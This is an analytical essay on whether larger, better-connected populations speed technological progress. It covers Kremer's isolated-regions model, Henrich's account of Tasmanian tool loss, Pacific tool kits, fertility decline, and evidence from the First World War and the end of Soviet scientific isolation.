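Isolated regions with different populations can be compared at the same point in time, which a single data series for the whole world doesn't allow. Around 10,000 BC, at the end of the ice age, rising seas flooded land bridges and nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. Kremer treats this as a natural experiment. If all five regions began with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more potential inventors and should have progressed faster.

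By 1500, just after Columbus restored contact, the larger of these regions had more advanced technology. The Old World was the most advanced. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers. Tasmanians were too, but they lacked Australian tools such as the boomerang and the spear-thrower. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

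| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population around 1500 (millions) | People per km² | People per km² in Kremer's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 407 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38.4 | 14 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.0012 to 0.005 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | 0 | not given |

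Population density can stand in for technology because these economies were Malthusian, meaning that better technology eventually led to more people rather than higher incomes. Ashraf and Galor's comparison of countries supports this assumption, but they did not test whether a larger population improves technology, which is the effect that matters here.

For the predictions in the last column, Kremer assumed that every region started with 0.031 people per square kilometre and equally good land. He then chose the research productivity that gives the Old World its actual density in 1500 and applied it to every region. The model reproduces one odd feature of the data. Mainland Australia has more than 100 times Tasmania's area but a similar density, while the Old World has only 11 times Australia's area but more than 150 times its density. In the model, the feedback between population and technology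 is very weak in a small region and very strong in a large one.

The Americas fit badly, since they had more than six times the predicted density. Kremer can raise the prediction to about 0.2 by assuming an initial world population of 10 million instead of 4 million and treating sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region. A more serious problem is that the research productivity he needs implies that each additional billion people raises population growth by 3.35 percentage points a year, over six times the 0.524 points in his own regression. At that rate, the Old World's population would have been growing by 1.4% a year in 1500 and would have become infinite in the 1570s. World population actually grew by about 0.25% a year in the sixteenth century. Kremer recognises that his estimates conflict and suggests that the simple research equation may partly explain why.

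### What four or five cases can prove

Four regions can be ranked in 24 orders, so the chance that their ranking by technology would match their ranking by land area by luck is 1 in 24. Adding Flinders Island as a fifth region lowers the chance to 1 in 120. These odds assume that every order was equally likely, and they don't rule out other causes that vary with land area. For example, a larger landmass also has more climates and more wild species that people might domesticate.

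Birchenall, drawing on the geographer Jared Diamond, argues that Eurasia's lead over the Americas and Australia may owe more to geographic advantages than to population. If geography explains why the Old World came first, only three inhabited regions are left to rank, and their order by population would match their order by technology by chance 1 time in 6. Flinders Island adds little evidence, because a tiny group can die out for many reasons.

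Birchenall therefore compares the Americas with sub-Saharan Africa. Both stretch from north to south across the equator, both had few plants and no large animals suitable for farming, and the Sahara partly isolated Africa from Eurasia. After farming began, Africa had more people and faster population growth, so on Kremer's theory it should have pulled ahead. But Birchenall finds that its farming methods were no more advanced than those in the Americas, and that it had no large cities when Europeans arrived. Teotihuacan, in Mexico, was among the ten largest cities in the world in AD 400. Any technology that reached Africa from Eurasia makes this harder to explain, since it should have put Africa further ahead.

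The comparison depends on what counts as advanced. Africans south of the Sahara smelted iron long before 1500, while nobody in the Americas did. Archaeologists disagree about whether sub-Saharan Africans invented the process or learned it from the north. Large cities reflect political organisation as well as technology.

Birchenall also uses genetic diversity to estimate population sizes before farming. Larger populations produce more mutations, and a population crash destroys diversity. Africans are the most genetically diverse people, which suggests that Africa once had the largest population, yet in his account farming began there later than anywhere else. But older populations also accumulate more diversity, and Birchenall accepts that current methods can't separate age from size. He argues that leading regions became locked into techniques that worked well, so the next breakthrough came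 from a less advanced region.

Neither comparison settles how much population mattered. Kremer's ranking matches his theory's prediction, but Birchenall's example shows that when two regions have broadly similar geography, the more populous one need not have the more advanced technology.

### How Tasmania lost tools

In Kremer's simple model, a small population progresses slowly but never goes backwards. Tasmania seems to have gone backwards. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, writes that Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool when Europeans arrived. Aboriginal Australians on the mainland, 200 kilometres away across the strait, had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including several kinds of net, sewn-bark canoes and axes with ground edges.

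Archaeologists can trace part of the decline. At Rocky Cape, they found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every 15 from 4,000 years ago, and none from later than about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones disappeared from Tasmanian sites at about the same time, although one archaeologist suspects that the bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals and that Tasmanians may never have fished. Meanwhile, stone tools became smaller and finer.

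Henrich explains how a society could lose some skills while improving others. Suppose everyone who learns to make nets tries to copy the best net-maker. Most end up worse than the master, because the skill is hard to pick up by watching. A few end up better, through luck or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of them. Average skill rises if the best learner is far enough above the rest to offset what a typical learner loses in copying. A larger group is more likely to include such a learner, just as the tallest person in a city is usually taller than the tallest in a village.

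Write N for the number of learners, c for the skill a typical copy loses, and w for how widely copies vary. Henrich's result is:

change in average skill per generation = w × (0.577 + ln N) − c

The constant comes from the probability distribution he uses for copying errors. Average skill falls if N is below e^(c/w − 0.577), so skills that are harder to copy need more learners. The table gives two cases, with changes in average skill in units of w.

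| Skill | Learners needed to keep it | Change per generation with 4,000 learners | Change with 1,000 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to copy (c = 8w) | about 1,700 | +0.87 | −0.52 |
| Easier to copy (c = 5w) | about 80 | +3.87 | +2.48 |

When the sea cut Tasmania off, its people lost contact with the larger population of learners on the mainland. Henrich calculates that an estimated 4,000 Tasmanians included around 800 learners of a given craft, after excluding children, old people and the sex that did not practise it. Such a fall in the number of learners could cause difficult skills that had been slowly improving to decline slowly, while simple ones continued to improve.

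The size of the effect depends on how often learners do exceptionally well. Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, found that Henrich's result still holds if copying errors follow a normal distribution, but is more fragile because exceptional learners are rarer. With a normal distribution, cutting the number of learners from 4,000 to 1,000 lowers the best learner's expected lead over the average by about 0.4 standard deviations, compared with 1.1 in Henrich's distribution.

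A rival explanation is that Tasmanians dropped tools they no longer needed in their climate. Henrich responds by comparing them with the people of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, who lived in an even colder maritime climate on similar food. The Fuegians had bows, barbed spears, seal nets and sewn clothing, and made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps using seven tools. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and stayed in contact with larger groups to the north. The comparison makes climate a poor explanation, but doesn't show whether the larger population or some other difference preserved the Fuegians' skills.

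### Tool kits on Pacific islands

Islands provide more cases than Kremer's regions and make it easier to tell who belonged to each population. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, compared the fishing and shellfish-gathering tools of ten Pacific island groups around the time of early European contact. They counted the kinds of tool in each group and the working parts in each tool. In an example from Ridley, a science writer, a stick for prying clams off a reef counts as one part and a baited bamboo crab trap counts as 16.

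Among the ten groups compared, those with larger populations had more kinds of tools, and more complex ones. Malekula, the smallest, had about 1,100 people and 13 kinds of tools, while Hawaii, the largest, had 275,000 people and 71 kinds. Each doubling of population was associated with about a fifth more kinds of tools.

Kline and Boyd also rated how much contact each group had with other islands. Four of the five groups with frequent contact had more kinds of tool than their population alone would predict, and four of the five with little contact had fewer. We would expect this if contact lets people learn from a larger population than their own, but ten cases are too few to measure the effect of contact with confidence. Hawaii, which had by far the largest population, also strongly influences the estimated effect of population size.

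Mark Collard and colleagues (2013) found a similar pattern in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, which covers 40 small-scale societies of farmers and herders. Population size explained 27% of the variation in the number of kinds of food-getting tool and 39% of the variation in the total number of parts in those tools. Population size remained the only significant factor after they accounted for the risk that food supplies would fail.

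### The dispute over population size

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) argue in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* that Henrich's model assumes an unrealistic way of learning. In many small societies, children mostly learn crafts from their parents. Simulations in which everybody copies a same-sex parent, or everybody copies the most common method, show no link between population and skill.

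Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016) that people usually learn from their parents first and then from anyone who is noticeably better. The Aka foragers of central Africa, for example, also learn from great hunters. Henrich's original paper had already shown that if only some learners copy the best person, skills change more slowly but the number of learners needed to keep them is the same. That calculation assumes that children who copy their parents lose no skill on average. If they lose some, a society needs more learners than he calculated, but the number of learners still matters.

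The evidence from Tasmania is more damaging to Henrich's account. According to Vaesen and colleagues, bone points are the only type of tool that Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and grinding the end. Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which are all harder to make. If difficulty determined what they lost, the bone points should have outlasted the canoes. Henrich and colleagues left a full answer for a separate paper, but noted that a simple tool can be part of a larger skill. Some of the bone tools were probably used to make warm clothing, so losing the points may have been part of losing a harder craft. This is plausible, but the evidence for such clothing is indirect, and many of the other tools on Henrich's list may never have existed in Tasmania.

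The two sides also disagree about how many studies support the theory. Vaesen and colleagues count eight studies that tested population size against at least one other explanation. Only two of them, the Pacific study and the one on farmers and herders, found that population mattered. Four of the other six found that complexity depended only on environmental risk, such as the danger of running out of food. Read (2012) disputes the Pacific result in *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity*.

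Henrich and colleagues object that several of the negative studies use much the same data and that one contains no test. Their main complaint is that the studies used the population of each named group, even when neighbouring groups traded and intermarried, whereas the theory concerns everyone who shares knowledge. One data set treats nine Shoshone groups in western North America as separate societies. Some of the population counts are also doubtful. For one Californian community, the source behind most of the negative results gives 360 people, while a specialist survey gives 3,900.

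This is a good reason to discount the negative results, but not to count them as support for the theory. Unless researchers measure contact independently, they can attribute any failure of the theory to unobserved contact. The Pacific study is valuable because it tried to measure contact, though only as high or low. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size and cultural complexity* (2023) still describes the evidence as mixed, with some signs that population predicts tool kits better among food producers than among hunter-gatherers. Laboratory results are also mixed. Larger groups kept more skill in several experiments, but *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* found the opposite with paper planes.

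Vaesen and colleagues also point out that larger societies have more specialists, who can master harder crafts because they practise them more. This is a problem for Henrich's explanation, but less of a problem for the broader claim that a larger population supports more technology, because specialisation is one way it could do so.

### Why this is mostly evidence about levels

For a single skill, Henrich's formula gives a growth effect, because a population above the threshold keeps improving the skill forever, and a larger population improves it faster. But he expects a shrinking society to stop losing skills once it has fallen back on techniques easy enough to maintain. If a growing society likewise moves on to harder techniques until it can barely maintain them, progress stops where c/w equals 0.577 + ln N. This limit is 7.5 with 1,000 learners and 14.4 with a million. A population a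 thousand times larger could therefore maintain skills not quite twice as hard to copy, which is a level effect.

The tool-kit studies record each society at only one date, so they cannot show whether technology on the larger islands was still advancing faster or had settled at a higher level. If Kremer's regions started with equal technology, the Old World must have advanced faster on average over the next 11,500 years. But as long as larger regions kept their lead in population, the ranking would be the same for any λ above zero, whatever the value of β, so it can't distinguish Romer's theory from Jones's.

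The evidence better supports a link between the size of a connected population and the complexity of the technology it can maintain. In Henrich's account, part of that link depends on how easily people forget. Books, drawings and surviving objects can preserve a technique after the last expert has died, which should weaken the effect in modern societies. For example, after European contact, weavers in Tonga lost a technique that had impressed Captain Cook's expedition, and people there began to reconstruct it from a tattered museum specimen.

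## The argument that a connected world research effort speeds growth

If isolation cost Tasmania some of its technology, contact among the world's researchers might speed technology up. The argument runs like this:

- Ideas cross borders, so people can use discoveries from anywhere.
- Researchers in contact can build on everyone's ideas and avoid repeating each other's work.
- Contact brings more people into research, because an invention can reach more buyers and talented people can reach teachers and colleagues.
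- Technology therefore grows faster worldwide.

In the idea production function, sharing ideas gives every region the same A, avoiding repetition raises δ or λ, and recruiting more people raises R. All three speed up discovery at first, but whether growth stays faster depends mostly on β.

The premises are reasonable, though limited. In *Globalization and Growth*, Grossman and Helpman note that ideas travel when scientists meet at conferences, when firms learn from the foreigners they do business with, and when people read publications or take products apart. The research they cite finds that much knowledge crosses borders, but far from all of it. They had argued in *Trade, Knowledge Spillovers, and Growth* (1991) that trade itself helps ideas spread, because people who do business abroad make more contacts there. A larger market also makes inventing more rewarding. Kremer notes that in the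 early models of Grossman and Helpman and of Aghion and Howitt, doubling the population more than doubles research output for this reason.

### Why the unit is the world

Kremer compares Belgium with Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, to explain why he treats the whole world as one unit. Belgium had fewer people, but it could use technologies invented by at least as many people as Zaire could. It was rich because its skills and institutions let it use foreign inventions, not because Belgians had invented a lot.

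Small countries can therefore grow much faster than the countries whose ideas they use. If a country's technology is at a quarter of the leaders' level, it can quadruple that level by copying. Doing so over 40 years would add 3.5 percentage points to its annual growth, but the gain ends when there is nothing left to copy.

Copying technology also requires more than contact with the countries that have it. Kenny (2023), in *The Ultimate Resource is Peaking*, argues that poor countries long lacked the schooling to use new technologies in production, though they benefited from imported medicine and cheaper food. In 1950, primary enrolment was below 10% in about a third of British and French colonies in Africa.

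### Trade in goods and exchange of ideas

Rivera-Batiz and Romer (1991), in *Economic Integration and Endogenous Growth*, studied what happens when two similar rich economies, previously isolated, open to each other. They analyzed trade in goods separately from the exchange of ideas and found that the effects depend on which inputs research requires.

In one version of their model, research needs trained people and existing ideas, as in Romer's 1990 theory. Suppose the two countries trade machines but don't share ideas. Inventors can now sell to twice as many customers, which makes trained people more valuable in laboratories. But manufacturers can also buy twice as many kinds of machine, which makes trained people more valuable in factories by the same proportion. Both countries become richer, but they grow no faster, because nobody has a reason to change jobs and researchers still know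 only what their own country has discovered.

Exchanging ideas does raise the growth rate in this version. If the two countries have made different discoveries, each researcher can draw on twice as many ideas and so makes twice as many new ones. Research also becomes more rewarding relative to factory work, so more people go into it.

In the other version, research uses the same mix of labour, skill and machines as manufacturing, and knowing more ideas doesn't directly help researchers. Trade in goods alone then raises growth, because a design costs the same to produce but has twice the market. Exchanging ideas as well doesn't raise growth any further.

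Rivera-Batiz and Romer conclude that either kind of integration can raise long-run growth if it lets the world exploit increasing returns in research. But both versions assume growth can continue forever without a growing workforce. If ideas get harder to find, the same gains raise only the level of technology.

### Joining two isolated regions

Suppose two regions have equal numbers of researchers and identical technology, which grows by 1% a year in each. Without contact, each region makes every discovery for itself. Once they join, twice as many researchers add to a single stock of ideas. With λ = 1, they make twice as many discoveries as either region did alone, and technology in both regions grows by 2% a year.

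If β is zero, growth stays at 2% for good. If β is 3, growth falls back to 1% and the level of technology ends up 26% higher, as with any other doubling of research effort. Spread evenly over a century, that gain adds about 0.23 percentage points a year to growth.

The table shows how much more advanced technology is in the joined regions than it would have been had they stayed isolated. In each column, research effort grows just fast enough to keep technology in an isolated region growing by 1% a year.

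| Years after joining | β = 0 | β = 0.2 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 28% | 27% | 22% | 15% |
| 50 | 65% | 58% | 39% | 21% |
| 100 | 172% | 130% | 63% | 25% |
| Long run | no limit | 32 times the level | 100% | 26% |

With β at 0.2, the estimate for computer chips, joining the regions has only a level effect, but over a century that effect is much closer to Romer's growth effect than to the gain with β at 3. Over that period, whether β is nearer 0.2 or 3 therefore matters more than whether it is exactly zero. Duplication also reduces the gain. If λ is 0.5 and β is 3, joining the regions raises the level by only 12%.

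Real regions would not have made identical discoveries, so suppose instead that pooling their ideas immediately doubles the level of technology. With β at 3, each further percentage gain now takes eight times as much work, but there are only twice as many researchers. Growth falls from 1% to 0.25%, and the technological lead over isolated regions shrinks from 100% to about 50% after 50 years and eventually to 26%. Slower growth after contact therefore wouldn't prove that contact did harm.

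When two regions connect their research, the smaller one gains more. If r is a third and one region has a tenth as many researchers as the other, isolation would leave its technology less than half as advanced as the other's in the long run. Connecting would raise the smaller region's long-run level of technology to 2.2 times what it would have been in isolation, and the larger region's by only 3%. The main research countries are already in contact, so their gain from each new link is probably closer to the 3%.

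### When connection raises long-run growth

The long-run growth formula so far has treated δ as a constant. If connection keeps making researchers more productive, δ grows too. Write d for its growth rate and n, as before, for the growth rate of research effort. With β above zero:

long-run growth rate of technology = (λn + d) / β

Connecting the world's research effort therefore raises long-run growth only if it raises λ, lowers β, or permanently speeds up the growth of research effort or its productivity. A one-time jump in δ or R raises the level but not the long-run growth rate. The table starts from λ = 1, β = 3 and research effort growing by 3% a year, and changes one thing at a time.

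| What connection does | Long-run growth | Long-run level |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00% | unchanged |
| Makes researchers 25% more productive, once | 1.00% | 8% higher |
| Doubles the number of researchers, once | 1.00% | 26% higher |
| Makes researchers 1% more productive every year | 1.33% | gain keeps growing |
| Makes research effort grow by 4% a year instead of 3% | 1.33% | gain keeps growing |
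| Raises λ from 1 to 1.2 | 1.20% | gain keeps growing |
| Lowers β from 3 to 2 | 1.50% | gain keeps growing |

A lower β is perhaps the least obvious of these. Contact would lower it if better access to other people's knowledge made research get harder more slowly, for example by sparing newcomers some of the learning that a larger stock of ideas requires. A one-time saving in learning time would not lower β.

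In some economic models, the spread of ideas sustains growth without any new inventions, because people improve by meeting others who know more. As Jones explains, this can go on for ever only because the models assume that somebody always has a better idea already. If there is instead a best technique in the world at any given time, copying ends once everyone has it. Two studies that apply such models to trade find that the total gains from trade may be three to ten times the usual estimates.

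### Cheaper communication, more links and larger teams

The most common reason for expecting connection to speed up growth is that it makes communication easier. Suppose researchers spend a fifth of their time finding, sending and waiting for information. If all of that became instant, they would have 25% more time for the rest of their work, and with β at 3 the level of technology would end up 8% higher. However easy communication became, it could never save more than that fifth of their time. Easier communication might also raise λ by limiting duplication, which would speed up growth for as long as the workforce kept growing.

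Estimates of r also already include the effects of past improvements in communication. The US figures of a quarter to a third cover 1948 to 2014, when jet travel, cheap telephone calls and the internet spread. If these made researchers more productive year after year, they caused some of the growth that the estimates attribute to extra researchers, and the true r is lower. Adding a separate gain from better connection to an r of a third therefore risks counting the same gain twice.

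Another claim is that each new researcher can exchange ideas with all the others. Doubling the number of researchers from 1,000 to 2,000 roughly quadruples the number of possible pairs, from 499,500 to almost two million. If every pair were equally likely to have an idea, λ would be 2. With β at 3 and a workforce growing by 3% a year, technology would then grow by 2% a year, instead of 1% with λ at 1.

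But researchers can't keep up with everyone in their field. If each keeps up with 50 others, doubling the workforce from 1,000 to 2,000 only doubles the number of active pairs, from 25,000 to 50,000, and λ is back at 1. A larger pool might still give each researcher a better choice of 50 contacts, which would raise λ somewhat above 1. Increasing the number of contacts from 50 to 100 would at best double δ, for a one-time gain of 26%. To keep raising growth this way, researchers would need ever more contacts, and their time is limited.

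Larger teams may be a sign that research is getting harder. Kenny contrasts the stirrup, whose inventor needed to know about horses, leather and ironworking, with the Covid-19 vaccine, which required doctoral-level knowledge of RNA and much else. No one person can learn all that, so people have to collaborate, and coordinating the work takes some of their time. If a discovery that once took two people now takes six, good links let the six work together, but each still contributes a third as much as before. Better links could make such teams cheaper to run, but they wouldn't make growth permanently faster unless the saving kept increasing.

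### Where more researchers could come from

That leaves the number of researchers. With λ at 1 and β at 3, research effort has to grow by 3% a year to keep technology growing by 1%. Research effort grew at about that rate until 2018, counting China and Russia along with the rich countries.

The number of researchers could keep growing for a long time. Jones estimates that the world has fewer than 10 million full-time researchers, only one or two in every thousand people. Growing at 3% a year, 10 million would become about 190 million after a century, around 2% of the world's present population. After two centuries it would be 3.7 billion, so growth at this rate has to end well before then.

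Jones thinks much of the increase could come from "new Einsteins", talented people who have so far had no chance to do research. The United States, western Europe and Japan together have about a billion people, and China and India each have at least as many. As the rest of the world develops, the number of researchers could increase threefold or even sevenfold. With r at a third, those increases would raise the level of technology by 44% or 91% in the long run. Jones calculates that if half the gain arrived within a century, it would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points a year to growth.

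At 3% a year, a threefold increase would take 37 years and a sevenfold one 65. The development of China and India could therefore keep research effort growing for decades after population stops growing, but it can happen only once. Their development also requires domestic schools, universities and research budgets, so only part of the gain would be due to better international links.

Rich countries also miss out on talent. According to work that Jones cites, women made up less than 3% of US inventors in 1976 and less than 12% in 2016. Removing the barriers women face could add up to 0.3 percentage points a year to US growth over the next century. Another study found that children who grow up around inventors are more likely to become inventors. Girls and children from poor neighbourhoods have less contact with inventors, even when they do equally well in maths.

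### What happens if the population shrinks

Falling birth rates counteract this effect. Umapathi and Gailey (2025), in *There is no optimal population size*, report that most countries now have a fertility rate at or below 2.1 children per woman, the level that keeps a population stable. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, expect low fertility to last. They say that policies that encourage births can change annual fertility rates a lot but have little effect on how many children women have over their lives.

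Jones worked out what happens if the number of researchers shrinks for ever along with the population. Write η for the rate at which it shrinks and g for the present growth rate of technology. Technology then approaches a ceiling:

highest level = present level × (1 + βg / (λη))^(1/β)

If β is 3, λ is 1, technology is now growing by 1% a year and the workforce is shrinking by 1% a year, technology never rises more than 59% above its present level. If β is zero, as Romer assumes, there is still a ceiling, at 2.7 times the present level. Jones calls this outcome the "Empty Planet", in which living standards stagnate while the population shrinks towards zero. Whether families average slightly more or slightly fewer than about two children decides between endless growth and this outcome.

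If two such shrinking regions join and double their initial growth to 2%, the ceiling rises from 59% to 91% above the present level when β is 3, and from 2.7 to 7.4 times the present level when β is zero. So when the workforce shrinks towards zero, connection has only a level effect, even in Romer's model.

The ceiling follows from assuming that the workforce shrinks forever. Jones himself points out that, for the next century, a rising share of people in research could more than make up for a falling population. This may matter most in China, whose growing number of researchers had offset most of the slowdown elsewhere. According to a summary published by MIT, China's working-age population will probably fall from a peak of one billion to about 300 million by 2100. To keep the same number of researchers, China would have to more than triple the share of working-age people who do research.

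### Two replies from 2026

Guillaume Marois and Wolfgang Lutz argue in *Low fertility may persist and could be good for the economy* (2026) that alarm about low birth rates rests on outdated assumptions. According to their research institute, IIASA, they compared countries' fertility with their scores on the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. In data up to 2023, they find that people in more developed countries tend to have fewer children, whereas earlier studies had suggested that fertility recovers once countries become highly developed.

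This makes a shrinking population more likely, which strengthens one of Jones's premises. They answer his pessimism separately, arguing that education, employment and productivity matter more for prosperity than population size, and that parents with fewer children can invest more in each. That may well hold for decades. But better schooling has only a level effect, so it can't make up for a workforce that keeps shrinking forever. Comparing fertility with development also doesn't measure how many new ideas people produce.

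*Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2026) tested the economic effects more directly. It compared birth rates in 1950 with economic growth between 1970 and 2020 in 107 countries, allowing for differences in initial income and in the number of younger and older workers. The 20-year gap allowed children born in 1950 to reach working age. The paper also made similar comparisons for wages in 722 local US labour markets.

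Places with lower birth rates later had higher output per working-age adult. According to MIT's summary, one fewer birth per 100 people each year was associated with about 22% more output per working-age adult after 40 years and 29% more after 60. Total output was no lower, despite the smaller workforce. Acemoglu and colleagues think a shortage of young workers pushes firms to adopt labour-saving technology. Countries with lower birth rates also had faster productivity growth and a larger share of patents in computing and communications. The paper concludes that the results are inconsistent with models in which a larger population drives growth.

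That conclusion goes too far for models in which ideas spread around the world. To compare countries, the statistical method removes any trend they all share. If a larger world population produced more ideas and every country used them, the benefit would be part of that shared trend, and the comparison could not detect it. The same problem arises with Belgium and Zaire, because a country with few births can still use the ideas of people born elsewhere.

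The patent results have a similar limit. They show that a larger share of inventions in low-birth countries was labour-saving, but these countries could still have produced fewer inventions overall. Acemoglu and colleagues also expect firms to respond mainly by adopting technology rather than inventing it. Adoption can bring a large gain, but like Belgium's use of foreign inventions, it depends on somebody else having invented the technology.

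They also studied deaths in the Second World War, to separate the effect of having fewer people from the effect of having fewer young people. Military deaths fell mostly on young men, while civilian deaths fell on all ages. Among 31 countries, military deaths equal to 1% of the population were associated with about 9% higher income per person in 1985. Civilian deaths equal to 1% of the population were associated with about 4% lower income, though that estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect. If anything, this suggests that the benefit comes from a scarcity of young workers, not from a smaller population in itself.

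The economics blogger Noah Smith also doubts the country results, because they weaken as the comparison allows for more differences between countries. Once it includes education, urbanisation and region together, the 50-year effect falls from 23% to 4%, with a standard error of 12 points. Another of his objections to the American results is that people, money and ideas move easily between US cities, so a company in Boston can patent a robot and use it in Gary, Indiana. Talented people also moved to cities such as Boston and San Francisco after 1970, which would have raised wages there regardless of birth rates in earlier decades.

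Smith also quotes the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, who warns against applying results from the past 70 years to today's lowest birth rates. At 1.56 children per woman, about 40% of the population remains after a century, compared with 3.5% at 0.75 children per woman. Acemoglu and colleagues agree that the coming declines lie outside the range of their data.

Birth rates are an indirect way to test the network argument, since they don't change which foreign ideas a researcher can use. A more direct test would follow researchers who suddenly gained or lost access to others' work, as some did because of war and border closures.

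## What happens when links between researchers are cut or added

Research described in Our World in Data's *The importance of social networks for innovation and productivity* (2019) found that inventors who work in the same place are 24% more likely to draw on each other's patents, and those who share an ethnic background 14% more likely. But people who live close together or know each other also tend to work on similar problems, so these figures don't isolate the effect of a link. Wars, open borders and new technology provide better evidence, because they changed which researchers could reach each other for reasons that had little to do with how their research was going.

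### The First World War and the boycott

Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven between 1915 and 1918. The First World War split the main scientific countries into an Allied camp, with Britain, France and later the United States, and a Central camp led by Germany and Austria-Hungary. After the war, Allied scientists kept German and Austrian colleagues out of many international meetings until 1926, to punish them for supporting it.

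Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, used the date stamps that Harvard's librarians put on arriving journals to measure how much World War I delayed deliveries. A German chemistry journal took 26 days to arrive before the war, about 500 days in 1917, and still 100 days in the early 1920s. The British journal *Nature* never took more than 27 days in the years they sampled.

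Iaria and colleagues then asked whether scientists who had relied on the other camp's best work fell behind. American biochemists had relied on research from Germany, which led the world in their field. Before the war, 32% of their citations to leading research went to work from what became the enemy camp, compared with 6% for American biologists. Iaria and colleagues calculated this share for every field in every country and followed 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930. They compared each scientist's output with that scientist's earlier output, and allowed for anything that affected all scientists in a given year.

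After 1914, scientists in a field as dependent on foreign research as American biochemistry published about a third fewer papers a year than those in a field like American biology, relative to before the war. Their yearly chance of producing work that led to a Nobel nomination fell by about 0.1 percentage points, as large as the prewar chance itself, though this estimate is based on only 234 nominees. They also coined fewer new scientific terms, and fewer that later appeared in patents. "Magnetron", for example, appeared in patents more than 9,000 times.

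Wartime disruption to research does not appear to explain the results. Iaria and colleagues got similar results when they left out chemists, many of whom worked on poison gas, and when they allowed for combat and deaths in each country. They also matched the scientists to more than 6,500 obituaries and found that those who depended on foreign work had not died in unusual numbers. Spite toward enemy scientists also explains little of the effect. Citations to the enemy's recent work fell by about 85% relative to citations to home-country work, but citations to the enemy's prewar work did not fall, so scientists apparently had not seen the new papers.

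Two results fit this account less well. Scientists who had relied on friendly foreign countries seem to have lost about half as much, but that estimate could be due to chance, and the gap between the two groups could be too in the main comparison (p = 0.14). German journals were reaching Harvard almost on time again by 1927, but the dependent fields had not caught up by 1930. Scientists may have lost years of training and contacts that journal subscriptions could not restore, or something else may have been holding those fields back.

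The loss was about twice as large for scientists who had relied on the top 1% of foreign research as for those who had relied on the top 3%. Scientists who were already productive bore most of the loss in absolute terms. A small amount of outstanding work therefore seems to matter much more than the number of links.

### The end of Soviet isolation

For most of the period from 1922 to 1992, Soviet mathematicians worked apart from the West. The authorities opened their letters to other countries and controlled where they published. The two communities came to specialise in different fields. In the late 1980s, the ratio of Soviet to American papers was 1.4 in integral equations but only 0.06 in statistics.

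Isolation also wasted effort. In January 1962, NASA announced that one of its satellites had discovered a new radiation belt around the Earth. Soviet rockets had found it in 1959, and English translations of the Soviet reports had come out in 1960 and 1961, but the information had not reached the people at NASA who needed it.

After American and Soviet mathematicians resumed contact around 1990, the share of the Americans' citations that went to Soviet research roughly tripled. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis, for example, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. A Soviet visitor turned out to come from a community that had done a lot of work on such problems.

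Close to 10,000 Russian scientists and engineers moved to the United States in the 1990s, according to census estimates cited by Ganguli (2014). In *Immigration & Ideas*, Ganguli (2012) tested whether they brought their ideas with them by matching Soviet-era papers by scientists who later moved with similar papers by scientists who did not. After the move, American researchers cited the migrants' old papers more often than the matched ones, even excluding the migrants' own citations. The increase was small, lasted only a few years, and was larger in chemistry and the life sciences than in physics and mathematics. In the published version, Ganguli (2015) also found that citations rose in the American cities and fields where migrants arrived. Citations to old papers probably understate what migrants bring, since much of their knowledge is never published.

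More ideas did not lead to more papers, at least in mathematics. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) compared Americans whose earlier work overlapped with Soviet specialities with Americans whose work did not. Complete overlap reduced a mathematician's output between 1992 and 2008 by about 2.2 papers, a third of the average. Few people overlapped that much, though. The average overlap among American thesis advisers was 0.09 on a scale where 1 is complete overlap, which implies a loss of about 0.2 papers.

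Borjas and Doran also used careers before 1992 to predict how many papers Americans would have written each year between 1992 and 1999.

| Mathematicians | Predicted papers a year | Actual papers a year |
|---|---|---|
| Americans with most overlap (top quarter) | 5,062 | 4,015 |
| Americans in the middle half | 3,519 | 3,607 |
| Americans with least overlap (bottom quarter) | 901 | 1,253 |
| Soviet émigrés in the United States | none | 371 |
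| Total | 9,482 | 9,245 |

The émigrés' work made up for much of the drop in the Americans' output, and the difference between the actual and predicted totals is small enough to be due to chance. In a similar comparison up to 2008, the actual total is slightly above the prediction, but chance could explain that difference too.

Borjas and Doran blame a shortage of jobs and attention. Although theorems are nonrival, mathematicians must compete for a limited number of professorships. Between 1990 and 1994, the full-time mathematics faculty at doctorate-granting universities grew by only about 2%, and unemployment among new doctorates reached 12% in 1991. Americans in the affected fields became more likely to move to weaker institutions or to stop publishing.

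The episode provides limited evidence about λ because the émigrés largely replaced people who would otherwise have done research, so the research workforce hardly grew. If universities had created a post for every émigré, total output might well have risen. Counting papers also misses any improvement in their content. Citations were about 4% higher than predicted once the émigrés' work was included, but that difference too was within the margin of error.

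### Computer networks in the 1980s

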